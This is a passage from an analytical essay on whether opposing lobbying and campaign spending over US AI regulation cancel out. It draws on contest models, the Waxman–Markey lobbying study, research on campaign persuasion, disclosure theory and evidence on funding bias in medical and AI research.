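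Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff point out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, citing a 1963 study of American trade policy. In *Counteractive Lobbying*, Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) theorize that this is defensive, and that groups lobby friendly legislators when opponents are trying to win them over.

Successful counteractive lobbying would be hard to detect, because the legislator would vote the same way as if nobody had lobbied. An observer might conclude that neither side's lobbyists had any influence, yet if one side stopped, the other might win the vote.

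Austen-Smith and Wright found evidence of this behaviour in the US Senate, but *The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court* describes the wider evidence on whether groups respond to their opponents as mixed. Hall and Deardorff explain differently why lobbyists talk to friendly legislators. They think lobbyists mostly provide information and labour to legislators who share their goals but are short of time. If so, two opposed lobbies would not cancel each other out in the same way, because each would be helping its own allies get more done.

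People on both sides of the fight over AI regulation describe their spending as a response to the other side's. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation, and that without it "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". Anthropic justified its first gift to Public First Action by warning that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI regulation, according to Michigan Public. Each side has a reason to say the other started it, but the order of events is consistent with each responding to the other.

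### A simple contest

Economists often study such fights with a model in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A side that spends $3 million against an opponent's $1 million would have a 75% chance of winning.

Let the first side's stake be *V* and the second side's be *W*. On average, the first side gains *V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*), minus the *x* it spends whether it wins or loses. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so it keeps spending until that increase is worth exactly a dollar:

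*V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

The second side reasons in the same way:

*W* × *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

The left-hand sides must be equal, so *V* × *y* = *W* × *x*. The sides therefore spend in proportion to their stakes, and the first side's chance of winning is *V*/(*V* + *W*). Putting this back into the first equation gives what each side spends:

*x* = *V*²*W*/(*V* + *W*)²

*y* = *VW*²/(*V* + *W*)²

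| Stakes | Spending | Total spent | First side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| 90 and 50 | 20.7 and 11.5 | 32.1 | 64% |
| 90 and 10 | 8.1 and 0.9 | 9 | 90% |
| 50 and 50, first side's dollars count double | 11.1 and 11.1 | 22.2 | 67% |

When each side has 50 at stake, their influence cancels completely. Together they spend 25, and each ends up with the same even chance that a coin toss would have given it. Both would be better off if they agreed to spend nothing, but neither can safely stop alone, because a side that spends nothing is certain to lose to a side that spends a dollar.

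With stakes of 90 and 10, the side with more at stake wins nine times in ten. Opposition still has some effect, but comes nowhere near undoing that side's influence. Total spending is also much lower than in the even contest, because the weaker side has little reason to fight and the stronger side doesn't need to spend much to win. Low political spending can therefore mean that one side dominates, rather than that money has little influence.

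The last row of the table shows that the two sides' spending may not cancel out even when their stakes and budgets are equal. If the first side has better lobbyists or an easier case to make, so that each of its dollars has the effect of two of the other side's, it wins two times in three.

The model makes several strong assumptions:

- There are only two sides, and each acts as a single player that knows the other's stake.
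- They choose their spending at the same time, and care only about the average financial result.
- One side gets everything it wants and the other gets nothing.
- Without any spending, each side would have an even chance.
- Only shares matter, so $1 against $1 gives the same odds as $50 million against $50 million.

The formula can be derived from all four kinds of theoretical argument that Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe for functions that turn effort into a chance of winning. Economists have also relaxed some of the assumptions. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), for example, examines contests between players who differ in how much they want the prize, how much each unit of effort achieves, and how well they bargain.

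By the end of the 2026 campaign, the side favoring lighter rules had spent $37 million to $50 million of the $79 million of AI money in congressional races. In the simple model, that gives it a 47 to 63 percent chance of winning, close to even. The 8-to-1 ratio for federal lobbying would give it an 89 percent chance, but much of that lobbying was not about AI rules.

Of the model's assumptions, the one about money fits AI politics worst. In the model, similar spending implies similar financial stakes. Real political spending is a poor measure of stakes, so the two sides' nearly equal election spending is not evidence that their stakes are nearly equal.

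### Lobbying over a climate bill

The Waxman–Markey bill of 2009 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute.

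Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated whether the two sides' lobbying over a climate bill had cancelled out. They first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose, without relying on what the companies said about themselves. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, Meng's research group in California, explains their method. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the bill would pass. If a company's share price tended to rise when the odds of passage rose, investors expected the company to gain from the bill, and if the price tended to fall, they expected it to lose.

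Companies with more at stake in the bill spent more on lobbying, as the contest model predicts. But lobbying by companies expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by those expected to gain. Meng and Rode calculated that all the lobbying together lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points (from 55 to 42 percent, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*). They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion. A 13-point change is worth that much if the bill would have prevented about $460 billion of climate damage.

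The 13 points come from a model of how lobbying works, since nobody could observe the bill's chances without lobbying. The data covered only publicly traded companies, leaving out private companies and campaign groups. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, reports that the publicly traded companies accounted for about 86 percent of the lobbying money. Meng and Rode also could not rule out the influence of other events, including the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' 60-vote majority.

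Still, this is the best evidence here against assuming that opposing lobbying cancels out. Companies with money at stake lobbied on both sides, and on balance their lobbying hurt the bill.

The Waxman–Markey evidence does not clearly favor either side of the AI fight. The companies that expected to lose from that bill were also defending existing law, which is generally easier than changing it. AI developers would be in the same position if Congress considered binding safety rules. The positions are reversed on preemption, where the side that wants lighter rules needs a new statute and its opponents only have to block one. Each side may be better at blocking the other's bill than at passing its own, which is consistent with neither having won a federal law.

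Meng and Rode also found that giving free permits to the right companies could have improved the climate bill's chances. Supporters of AI rules can similarly change a bill to suit its strongest opponents. New York weakened the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future then supported it. A concession like this reduces the spending against a bill, but it may also remove the part that made the bill worth passing.

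### Who wins in Washington?

Waxman–Markey was one unusually expensive fight. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) examined what usually happens. They drew a random sample of lobbying organisations, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one which issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the sale of bear organs. They interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

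They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not those people worked together, and compared the sides' resources on each issue. The side with larger campaign contributions got what it wanted 47 percent of the time, and the side that spent more on lobbying did so 52 percent of the time. Across all eight resources, including friends in government and number of members, the side with more won between 45 and 56 percent of the time.

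Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money hardly matters, although these results make it look that way. A strong campaign for change tends to provoke a strong campaign against it, so the two sides' resources rise together. Rich and poor groups also often work on the same side, so they win or lose together. And wealthy groups may already have got much of what they wanted in earlier fights, in which case they could lose half of the new ones and remain far ahead.

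Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. The side defending existing policy had far more resources on seven of these issues and won six. The side seeking change had far more on the other 12, and policy changed on five of them, close to the rate of about 40 percent for all issues. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a big advantage helps defenders more than challengers.

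A fuller statistical analysis did find that relative resources mattered. It compared sides that had a fairly small share of the resources with sides that had a fairly large share, holding other influences constant. For defenders of existing policy, the larger share raised the chance of success after two years from 76 to 94 percent. For challengers, it raised the chance of getting at least some change from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

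The 52 percent figure for lobbying money is also imprecise. It comes from 64 issues, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40 to 64 percent. Baumgartner and colleagues say they would expect at least a 60–40 split if money bought influence, and a sample this small can't rule out such a split. Most of their measures also describe an organisation's total resources rather than what it spent on the issue in question, and they did their interviews years before super PACs existed.

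The president mattered more than money. When an administration pushed for change, the estimated chance that existing policy would last two years fell from 88 to 29 percent. The Trump administration has wanted Congress to override state AI laws since 2025, and on this evidence its support should help the side that wants lighter rules more than any super PAC. But policy changed significantly within two years on only seven of the 12 issues where an administration sought change, and Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws.

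### Do campaign ads have any effect to cancel?

Two campaigns can leave an election result unchanged because their ads offset each other or because neither campaign's ads work. If one side stopped advertising, its opponent would gain votes in the first case but not in the second.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends its message to a random group of voters but not to others, and researchers later compare how the two groups vote or say they will vote. Opponents don't know who got the message, so they can't aim their replies only at those voters. If the message works, the comparison should show an effect even when the other side advertises just as heavily.

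In general elections, campaign contact in the last two months had an average effect of about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact persuaded one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading was one in 175. Messages sent months earlier sometimes worked at first, but the effect wore off before election day. In one experiment with television ads for Rick Perry's campaign for Texas governor, the effect was gone within a week.

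Kalla and Broockman think most voters follow their party by the time of a general election. In ballot measures, which have no party labels, campaign contact moved votes by 3.2 percentage points on average. The estimate for primaries was 4.5 points, but it was so uncertain that the true average could be zero. In one of their own experiments, during a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, visits to voters' homes had raised support for a candidate by about 11 points a week later.

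Most of these experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits. Kalla and Broockman say there is less evidence about television and online ads, on which the AI super PACs rely heavily. Each experiment also measured the effect of only a small part of a campaign, so a long series of ads could have a larger effect. The experiments measured persuasion, so campaigns could still win by getting more of their supporters to vote.

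This makes the general election a poor place to look for AI spending that cancels out. If ads for congressional candidates persuade almost nobody in November, neither network had much influence over voters for the other to offset. The primaries are a better place to look, and most of the networks' money went there. But the two sides usually backed candidates in different races, and an ad in a Texas primary can't win back votes that an opponent's ad moved in Illinois. The Bores race was the main exception. Elsewhere, any cancelling would have to happen in Congress, when members one network helped elect vote against members the other helped elect.

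The experiments also don't measure legislators' fear of being attacked, which doesn't depend on whether the ads would change votes. The promise of help from the other network could offset that fear, but only if legislators trust the promise.

### When both sides want the same thing

In the contest model, the two sides' spending cancels when they want opposite outcomes and adds up when they want the same one. Suppose two rival groups have $10 million each and a third group has $1 million. If the rivals oppose each other, each has an even chance of winning. If they both want something the third group opposes, they have a combined $20 million and win 95 percent of the time.

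Groups that fight on one subject often cooperate on another. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually disagreed about drug prices, lobbied together for federal money to buy medicine for patients without adequate insurance. Each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500, and the campaign succeeded. Telephone companies and consumer groups also campaigned together against a tax on phone calls, but they failed even though no organised group explicitly opposed them.

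On copyright, lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic could push in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Both companies lobby on the issue, and both would save money if they could train models on books and music without paying for them. Both also need data centres, so their interests may overlap there too, whatever they think about safety testing.

Leaders of both networks have said they could accept preemption under the right federal law. Their spending partly cancels out while they disagree about what that law should contain, but it would support the same goal if they reached a deal.

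### People whom neither side represents

Texas Politics' *Special Interest Theory and Group Competition* says the average citizen is "not a major factor" in theories of competition between pressure groups. Competition between two evenly matched, well-funded groups can therefore produce a law that suits both of them and ignores everyone else's interests.

Baumgartner and colleagues found large gaps between the public's concerns and the issues lobbyists worked on. At the time, Americans told Gallup that the country's biggest problems included crime, the economy and education. Lobbyists were more likely to be working on health, the environment, transport or banking. None of the 98 issues in their study was about raising the minimum wage or expanding benefits for the unemployed. Part of the difference arises because Gallup asked for the single most important problem, while lobbyists also work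 on small ones, but it also reflects who can afford a lobbyist.

Comparing the two sides' resources can't reveal this bias, because the comparison leaves out subjects that nobody lobbies on. The Cato Institute's review of the book makes the related point that money may not bring a group victory but does assure it a chance to compete.

Many Americans worry about what AI will do to jobs and energy bills, according to Michigan Public. These worries appear in campaign ads, but the two main networks are not fighting over them. A deal between the networks could make things worse for some workers. For example, Congress could pass strong rules for frontier models and, in return, override all other state AI laws. Public First might then get the safety testing it wants and Leading the Future its single national standard, while workers would lose state protections against being fired by an automated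 system. The three main bills in Congress would not do this, but equal spending on both sides would not rule it out.

Unions speak for some of these workers, but business won nine of the 11 cases in which Baumgartner and colleagues found the two on opposite sides. Business did less well against citizens' groups working with unions or professional associations, winning nine of 16. People in other countries will also live with the effects of American AI rules, but they have even less say because they can't vote in American elections or legally give money to super PACs.

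### What happens if nothing changes?

If two sides block each other, existing policy stays in place. That was the usual result in the study of 98 issues, where policy had not changed on 68 of them after two years and on 58 after four. Legislators have little time, opponents can raise doubts about any proposal, and many people can stop a bill.

Equal spending therefore doesn't give both sides equal chances. If a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing when nobody spends anything, campaigns that perfectly offset each other would leave it at 20 percent, and its opponents would still be four times as likely to win.

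Rogelberg suggests that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First. The first claim is only partly right, because delay also denies Leading the Future the national standard it wants and leaves supporters of lighter rules fighting in many states at once.

Delay also has different effects when the technology keeps changing. A speed limit means roughly the same thing after ten years, but an AI law written for one generation of models may miss the main dangers of the next or impose duties that no longer make sense. If Congress does nothing because the two sides block each other, developers will go on making most of the decisions about what to build and release, which favours them over people who want those decisions slowed down.

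Deadlock can also end suddenly. Of the 40 issues on which policy had changed after four years, 27 saw significant change and only 13 modest change. Baumgartner and colleagues think this happens because legislators tend to act together once they believe a change is coming. A serious AI accident could convince them that one is. Congress would then probably turn to bills and experts it already knew, so spending that seemed wasted during years of deadlock could suddenly influence policy.

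### How both sides gain access

Political money also affects whom legislators listen to. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Michigan Public that this kind of spending shapes "who is at the table" when Congress writes laws. When one network gains access, the other doesn't lose it. If a senator who used to hear mainly from teachers and hospitals now meets OpenAI one day and Anthropic the next, both companies have gained access and another group has probably lost some.

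Senior officials are especially useful allies, and businesses find them more easily. In the study of 98 issues, the average business had more than twice as many allies among party leaders and White House officials as the average citizens' group. Yet the side with more of these allies won only 45 percent of the time, often because its opponents had some too. The allies may have offset each other in the final result, but groups without any had a harder time getting their concerns considered.

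Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying suggests why access is valuable even if it changes nobody's mind. A congressional office that wants to do something about AI needs people who can explain how models work, define technical terms and draft the text. AI companies have many such people, and Anthropic could supply a whole draft bill. Even if OpenAI had answered with its own draft and disagreed on every contested clause, Congress would still have been choosing between texts written by AI developers.

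## Do two biased sides add up to balanced evidence?

Two biased sides can give a listener accurate evidence if outsiders can check their claims, both sides know the facts and can afford to study them, and they want the listener to reach opposite conclusions. In the fight over AI rules, claims about compliance costs come closest to meeting these conditions. Claims about catastrophic risk are far from meeting them, and on some questions both sides would benefit if the listener believed the same false claim.

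### How rivals can bring out the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between people with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can hide what they know but can't falsify it.

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether outsiders should test every AI model before its release. The tests would catch between 0 and 10 serious faults a year, but the legislator has no idea where in that range the number falls. A developer has a study that gives the number, and it can publish the study or keep quiet. The developer wants the legislator to think the number is low.

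If the number is 3, the developer publishes it, because the legislator would otherwise guess 5. If the number is 8, the developer withholds it, and a naive legislator still believes 5.

A more sophisticated legislator wonders why the developer is keeping quiet. A developer with a number below 5 would have published it, so the number must be between 5 and 10, or about 7.5 on average. But a developer with a 6 or a 7 would rather publish than have the legislator assume 7.5, so the number must be higher still. If the legislator keeps reasoning this way, only a developer with a 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the legislator learns the truth from one biased source and doesn't need a second.

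Now suppose a safety group has a copy of the same study. If the number is 8, the group publishes it, and if the number is 3, the developer does. Even the naive legislator learns the truth without thinking about anybody's motives, because whenever the legislator is wrong, one side would benefit from the truth coming out and has the proof.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed listener, unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In many other settings, the listener needs both competition and a good deal of scepticism.

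The example fails if its conditions change slightly. If only the developer has the study, the naive legislator's estimate stays at 5 when the truth is 8. If there is no study, the developer can say 1 and the group can say 9, and the midpoint will be 5 whatever the truth is. If both would benefit from the legislator believing 10, neither will correct the mistake.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

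The legislator's example starts with a finished study, but somebody has to pay for the research first. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two opposed advocates may do more research than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the reasoning. A decision maker often can't judge how hard an investigator has worked, and so can only offer rewards that depend on the decision. Evidence for a change and evidence against it cancel out, so an investigator who found both looks the same as one who found nothing.

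In an invented example of how expensive this can be, Congress can make AI rules stricter, make them lighter or leave them alone. Each search for evidence, whether for stricter or lighter rules, costs $10,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Congress changes the rules only if it receives evidence for one direction and none for the other.

An investigator who gets a bonus whenever the rules change has a 40 percent chance of earning it by searching in one direction. Searching in both raises the chance only to 48 percent, because the rules stay the same if both searches succeed and their findings cancel out. The bonus would have to be $125,000 to make those extra 8 points worth $10,000, and Congress would pay $60,000 on average. If each search succeeded more than half the time, no bonus would give the investigator a reason to search in both directions, since the second search would lower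 the chance of being paid.

Two advocates who each earn a bonus only if Congress moves in their direction are much cheaper. Each wins 24 percent of the time, so a bonus of about $42,000 covers the cost of searching. On average Congress pays each $10,000, or $20,000 in total, for the same evidence.

Congress doesn't need to pay these bonuses for AI policy, because the outcome already rewards the companies and donors. The argument also depends on the neutral investigator working only for a bonus. A government scientist on a fixed salary who cares about the answer may look for evidence on both sides anyway. Such scientists are especially useful on questions neither side wants to study.

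Advocates also have to keep looking for evidence once the other side has found some. Beniers and colleagues show that an advocate may give up at that point unless there is also a reward for keeping things as they are. Both sides of the AI fight have this incentive, because each would much prefer no federal law to the other side's law.

### Can outsiders check the claims?

The main arguments about AI rules mix facts that outsiders can check with predictions that they can't.

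| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they can't check in time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules cost too much | What companies spend on staff, audits and reports under existing laws | Which products companies would have built without the rules |
| Rules help China catch up | How long a rule delays a release, and how American and Chinese models score on the same tests | Whether the delay would change who leads in five years |
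| AI could cause a catastrophe | What current models can do in tests, and what has gone wrong so far | How likely a future model is to cause a disaster |

Competition between the two sides works best for compliance costs. Complying with the EU's AI Act, for example, would cost a company without a quality management system many times more than a company that already has one. A campaigner could honestly quote either figure, but a listener who hears both can ask which kind of company the rule would affect.

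Checking forecasts against outcomes works worst for estimates of the chance of a disaster. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 20 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 80 percent likely if the first expert is right and 99 percent likely if the second is, so those ten years would not settle the argument. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but by then it would be too late for a law to prevent it.

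Claims about China can only partly be checked. A developer could document that waiting for approval had delayed a model by six weeks, and its critics could check the dates, but neither could prove how the delay affected American leadership in AI.

### Do both sides have the facts?

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) points out that most theories of this kind, including Milgrom and Roberts's, assume that the rival parties know the same things. That is far from true of AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes how only developers can see their records of users' conversations, their internal safety incident reports and much of the data they use to shape their models. Independent researchers struggle to check safety claims without these.

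Anthropic is a partial exception to the idea that only the side favoring lighter rules has inside information, because it knows as much about its own models as OpenAI knows about its models. But Anthropic can't publish OpenAI's incident reports, and it has commercial reasons to withhold some of what is in its own. If outside evaluators got the same access as employees, which Amodei now says he supports, people without a product to sell would have this inside information.

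Adding a second biased source can even reduce what a listener learns. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, each party has different evidence and may lose something by disclosing it, as when publishing a safety test might reveal a company's methods to its competitors. If the company is the only source, it may publish a good result anyway, because Congress would take silence as bad news. If it expects a university to publish its own tests, it may stay silent, because it expects those tests to move Congress some of the way towards the truth anyway. Congress then gains the university's evidence but loses the company's, and can end up worse informed even though the company and the university wanted opposite decisions.

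The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it. A company that expects others to reveal the truth gains less by staying silent, so an extra source encourages it to disclose. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

Fines for hiding AI incidents could therefore make the rivalry between the two sides more informative, as well as getting companies to report the incidents, but only if the fines are large enough. SB 53's maximum fine is trivial for the largest developers, so a company might easily lose more by disclosing an embarrassing incident than by paying the fine.

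### Can both sides afford the research?

Supporters of stricter AI rules can afford research much more easily than they can match technology companies' lobbying. Philanthropists already pay for a lot of that research, though they are more likely to fund a new way of testing models than a study of what a reporting rule costs a hospital.

When one side has more at stake, even a well-meaning decision maker can end up with evidence from that side only. Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019), in *Searching for evidence*, imagine a judge who must approve or reject a firm's proposal, such as a merger, based on three separate questions. The firm has so much at stake that it studies all three. The regulator opposing it has less to gain and may study none, because its findings would probably not outweigh the firm's.

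Gössl and colleagues found that the judge can sometimes do better by refusing to consider one of the questions. This reduces the firm's advantage and can make research worthwhile for the regulator. The judge gives up any evidence on that question but hears from both sides about the other two.

A federal AI bill that covered model testing, copyright, hiring software and data centres could have the same problem as the three-question case. A large developer could send specialists to argue about every part, while a nonprofit with ten staff might manage only one. Separate bills would give smaller groups a better chance of producing evidence that matters, though Congress might then miss connections between the subjects.

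### Do the sides want people to believe opposite things?

The two sides do disagree about whether particular rules are worth having. OpenAI would have good reason to correct a safety group that exaggerated what an audit would achieve, and the group would have reason to reply if OpenAI exaggerated the cost.

The two sides have much less reason to disagree about how powerful AI will become. Developers attract investors by persuading them that future models will be far more capable. Safety groups attract donors by warning of the same thing, and supporters of lighter rules use it to argue that America must stay ahead of China. All of them may be right, but none has much reason to pay for research suggesting that AI will matter less than people expect. Their agreement on this question is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is.

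Both sides may also neglect ordinary harms. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and much of the philanthropic money goes to the same kinds of work.

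### Drug companies and their own products

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding shifts findings, because many studies address similar questions and most disclose their funding. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

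The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to have them. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

| What the review compared | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
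| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on whether products work as moderate in quality, on conclusions as low, and on harms as very low. The range for harms is so wide that sponsorship could push those results either way.

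The last row is surprising because the sponsored studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The review found no difference on most other standard checks of method. A reader who looked only for sloppy work would have missed the bias, which can enter earlier, when a company decides which question to ask or which rival drug to test against.

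Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, and those trials should succeed more often. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results. It also doesn't explain what happens when companies test their products against each other. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) cites research on company-funded trials that compared two statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The results favoured whichever statin the sponsor made, even though two drugs can't each be better than the other.

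Industry funding may bias results less when other funders share the cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those funded by industry together with others. The difference may also arise because companies choose to be the only sponsor when they are most confident of a favourable result.

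### Two industries and one question

Mandrioli and colleagues also studied a case in which rival industries paid for research on the same question. Makers of artificial sweeteners want people to believe that diet drinks help them lose weight, or at least do no harm, while sugar companies would benefit if people believed the opposite. The researchers collected 31 reviews of the evidence, published between 1978 and 2014. They counted a conclusion as favourable to the sweeteners even if it only said that the evidence was unclear.

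| Who paid, or who wrote the review | Favourable conclusions |
|---|---|
| Sweetener industry paid | 4 of 4 |
| Sugar or water industry paid | 0 of 4 |
| Government, charity or no declared funder | 15 of 23 |
| Authors with no known food-industry ties | 1 of 9 |

The last row overlaps with the others because it sorts the same reviews by their authors' interests. Mandrioli and colleagues originally gave its figure as 4 of 9 in two places, a typing error they fixed in *Correction* (2020).

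The eight industry reviews split evenly, four on each side, so someone who read only those might have concluded that the question was unresolved. Authors without known industry ties were 8 to 1 against the sweeteners. The two industries' biases were opposite and apparently equal in size, but the average of their conclusions still didn't match the view of the least conflicted reviewers.

The numbers are small, and the reviewers without ties could have been wrong. Most reviews of every kind used weak methods. But the 15 favourable reviews in the third row are another reason not to rely on declared funding, since Mandrioli and colleagues found that 13 of the 31 reviews had authors with undisclosed conflicts of interest. Readers may have taken many of those reviews as neutral between the two industries.

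### Who funds research on AI?

Research on AI funding hasn't yet produced anything as direct as the Cochrane review. The main studies measure who pays, which papers get attention and which subjects researchers choose, but not whether a company's money makes a study more likely to reach the conclusion the company wants.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funders and 2 percent of those with none.

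Company-funded papers also cited each other more than one would expect, probably partly because companies can pay for better computers and choose the strongest researchers. The figures are minimums, because they count only the funding that papers acknowledge, and they end just as public interest in chatbots was taking off.

Some of the newer figures from Strauss and colleagues reflect well on the companies. Safety and reliability papers made up about 18 percent of the companies' output on generative AI, against about 13 percent for the universities. But companies had mostly stopped publishing on ethics and bias, leaving that subject to academics. Much of the companies' safety research also makes their products more reliable, which helps sales. Some of the study's funders, including Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, the Omidyar Network, have their own interest in the issue. Strauss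 and colleagues also call for more outside access to company data, which would benefit researchers like them.

Social media research may give a better idea of how much influence goes unseen. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X in 295 papers from leading scientific journals. They found that 49 percent of the papers had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from one of the companies, but only 20 percent disclosed such a link anywhere. Of the papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such a link.

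Editors often had links too. Those who did handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed the editors' links. ProMarket reports that only 2 percent of economists in a survey thought other academic economists disclosed their conflicts of interest adequately.

A link to a company doesn't mean that a researcher's findings are wrong, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues count a Google grant as a link even if the paper is about the platform X. Their more worrying finding is that company links were unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. They can't show that the companies caused this, but a company would rather have scientists study its users' mistakes than its own design. Strauss and colleagues similarly complain that AI developers concentrate on malicious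 users in their risk reports and say little about harm from ordinary commercial use.

Policymakers can read research written for them without learning who funded it. Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* lists 329 papers on policy questions that mattered to Google, all with some financial link to the company. Of these, 179 had authors whom Google had funded directly, and 85 of those papers did not acknowledge the funding. The report gives the nondisclosure rate as 26 percent, apparently by dividing 85 by all 329 papers, but among the 179 it is 47 percent. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, cited one Google-funded author in written answers to Congress without mentioning the funding, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Oracle, which was suing Google over copyright, confirmed in 2016 that it was one of the Google Transparency Project's funders, so the watchdog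 had an interested backer too.

Some research receives money from both sides. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, had support from Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and OpenAI gave its authors free computing of the kind they were studying. They disclosed all this, but a reader still couldn't tell whether the money had influenced them, or in which direction.

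The evidence about research on the stricter-rules side is thinner. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found a close-knit group that has its own jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and has a lot of influence on policy for its size. They warned that its members could come to think too much alike. Shared beliefs and shared funders could plausibly bias research in this way, but an observational study can't measure how large the bias is.

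As with the statin trials, researchers could measure funding bias on both sides. They could collect studies in which company-funded and philanthropy-funded teams tested the same model for the same dangerous ability, and check whether the results tended to favor their funders' interests. If they did, we would at least know the direction of each side's error on questions that a test can answer.

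## How much should an observer discount each side?

An observer should give most weight to claims that anyone can check and claims that the speaker had a reason not to make. Much of what both sides say about AI rules fits neither description and should hardly change anyone's mind, but an observer shouldn't assume it is false.

### Does a motive make a claim less likely to be true?

Neither OpenAI's profits nor a safety researcher's grants affect whether a safety rule works, so one could object that an observer should ignore motives altogether. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the "genetic fallacy".

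The objection is right about arguments and data that people can check for themselves. If a technology lobbyist says a bill's definition of AI would cover ordinary spreadsheets, a reader can look up the definition, and it makes no difference who pays the lobbyist.

Testimony is different. If the same lobbyist says that a company's engineers spent 4,000 hours complying with a state law, hardly anyone outside the company can check, so the only evidence is the lobbyist's word. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the lobbyist would still have said 4,000 if the true figure had been 400.

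Motives also matter when a speaker chooses which facts to present. Suppose a trade group asks 20 companies what a law cost them and publishes the five highest answers. A reader who checks all five will find nothing wrong but will still overestimate the law's cost. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an opponent with the same survey would publish the other 15 answers, but real opponents often don't have them.

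People could check many other claims in principle but don't have time. For example, someone who reads only the headline about an economic model with hundreds of equations is effectively taking the modelers' word for it.

### Working out the discount

A likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should change a listener's belief. It is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false.

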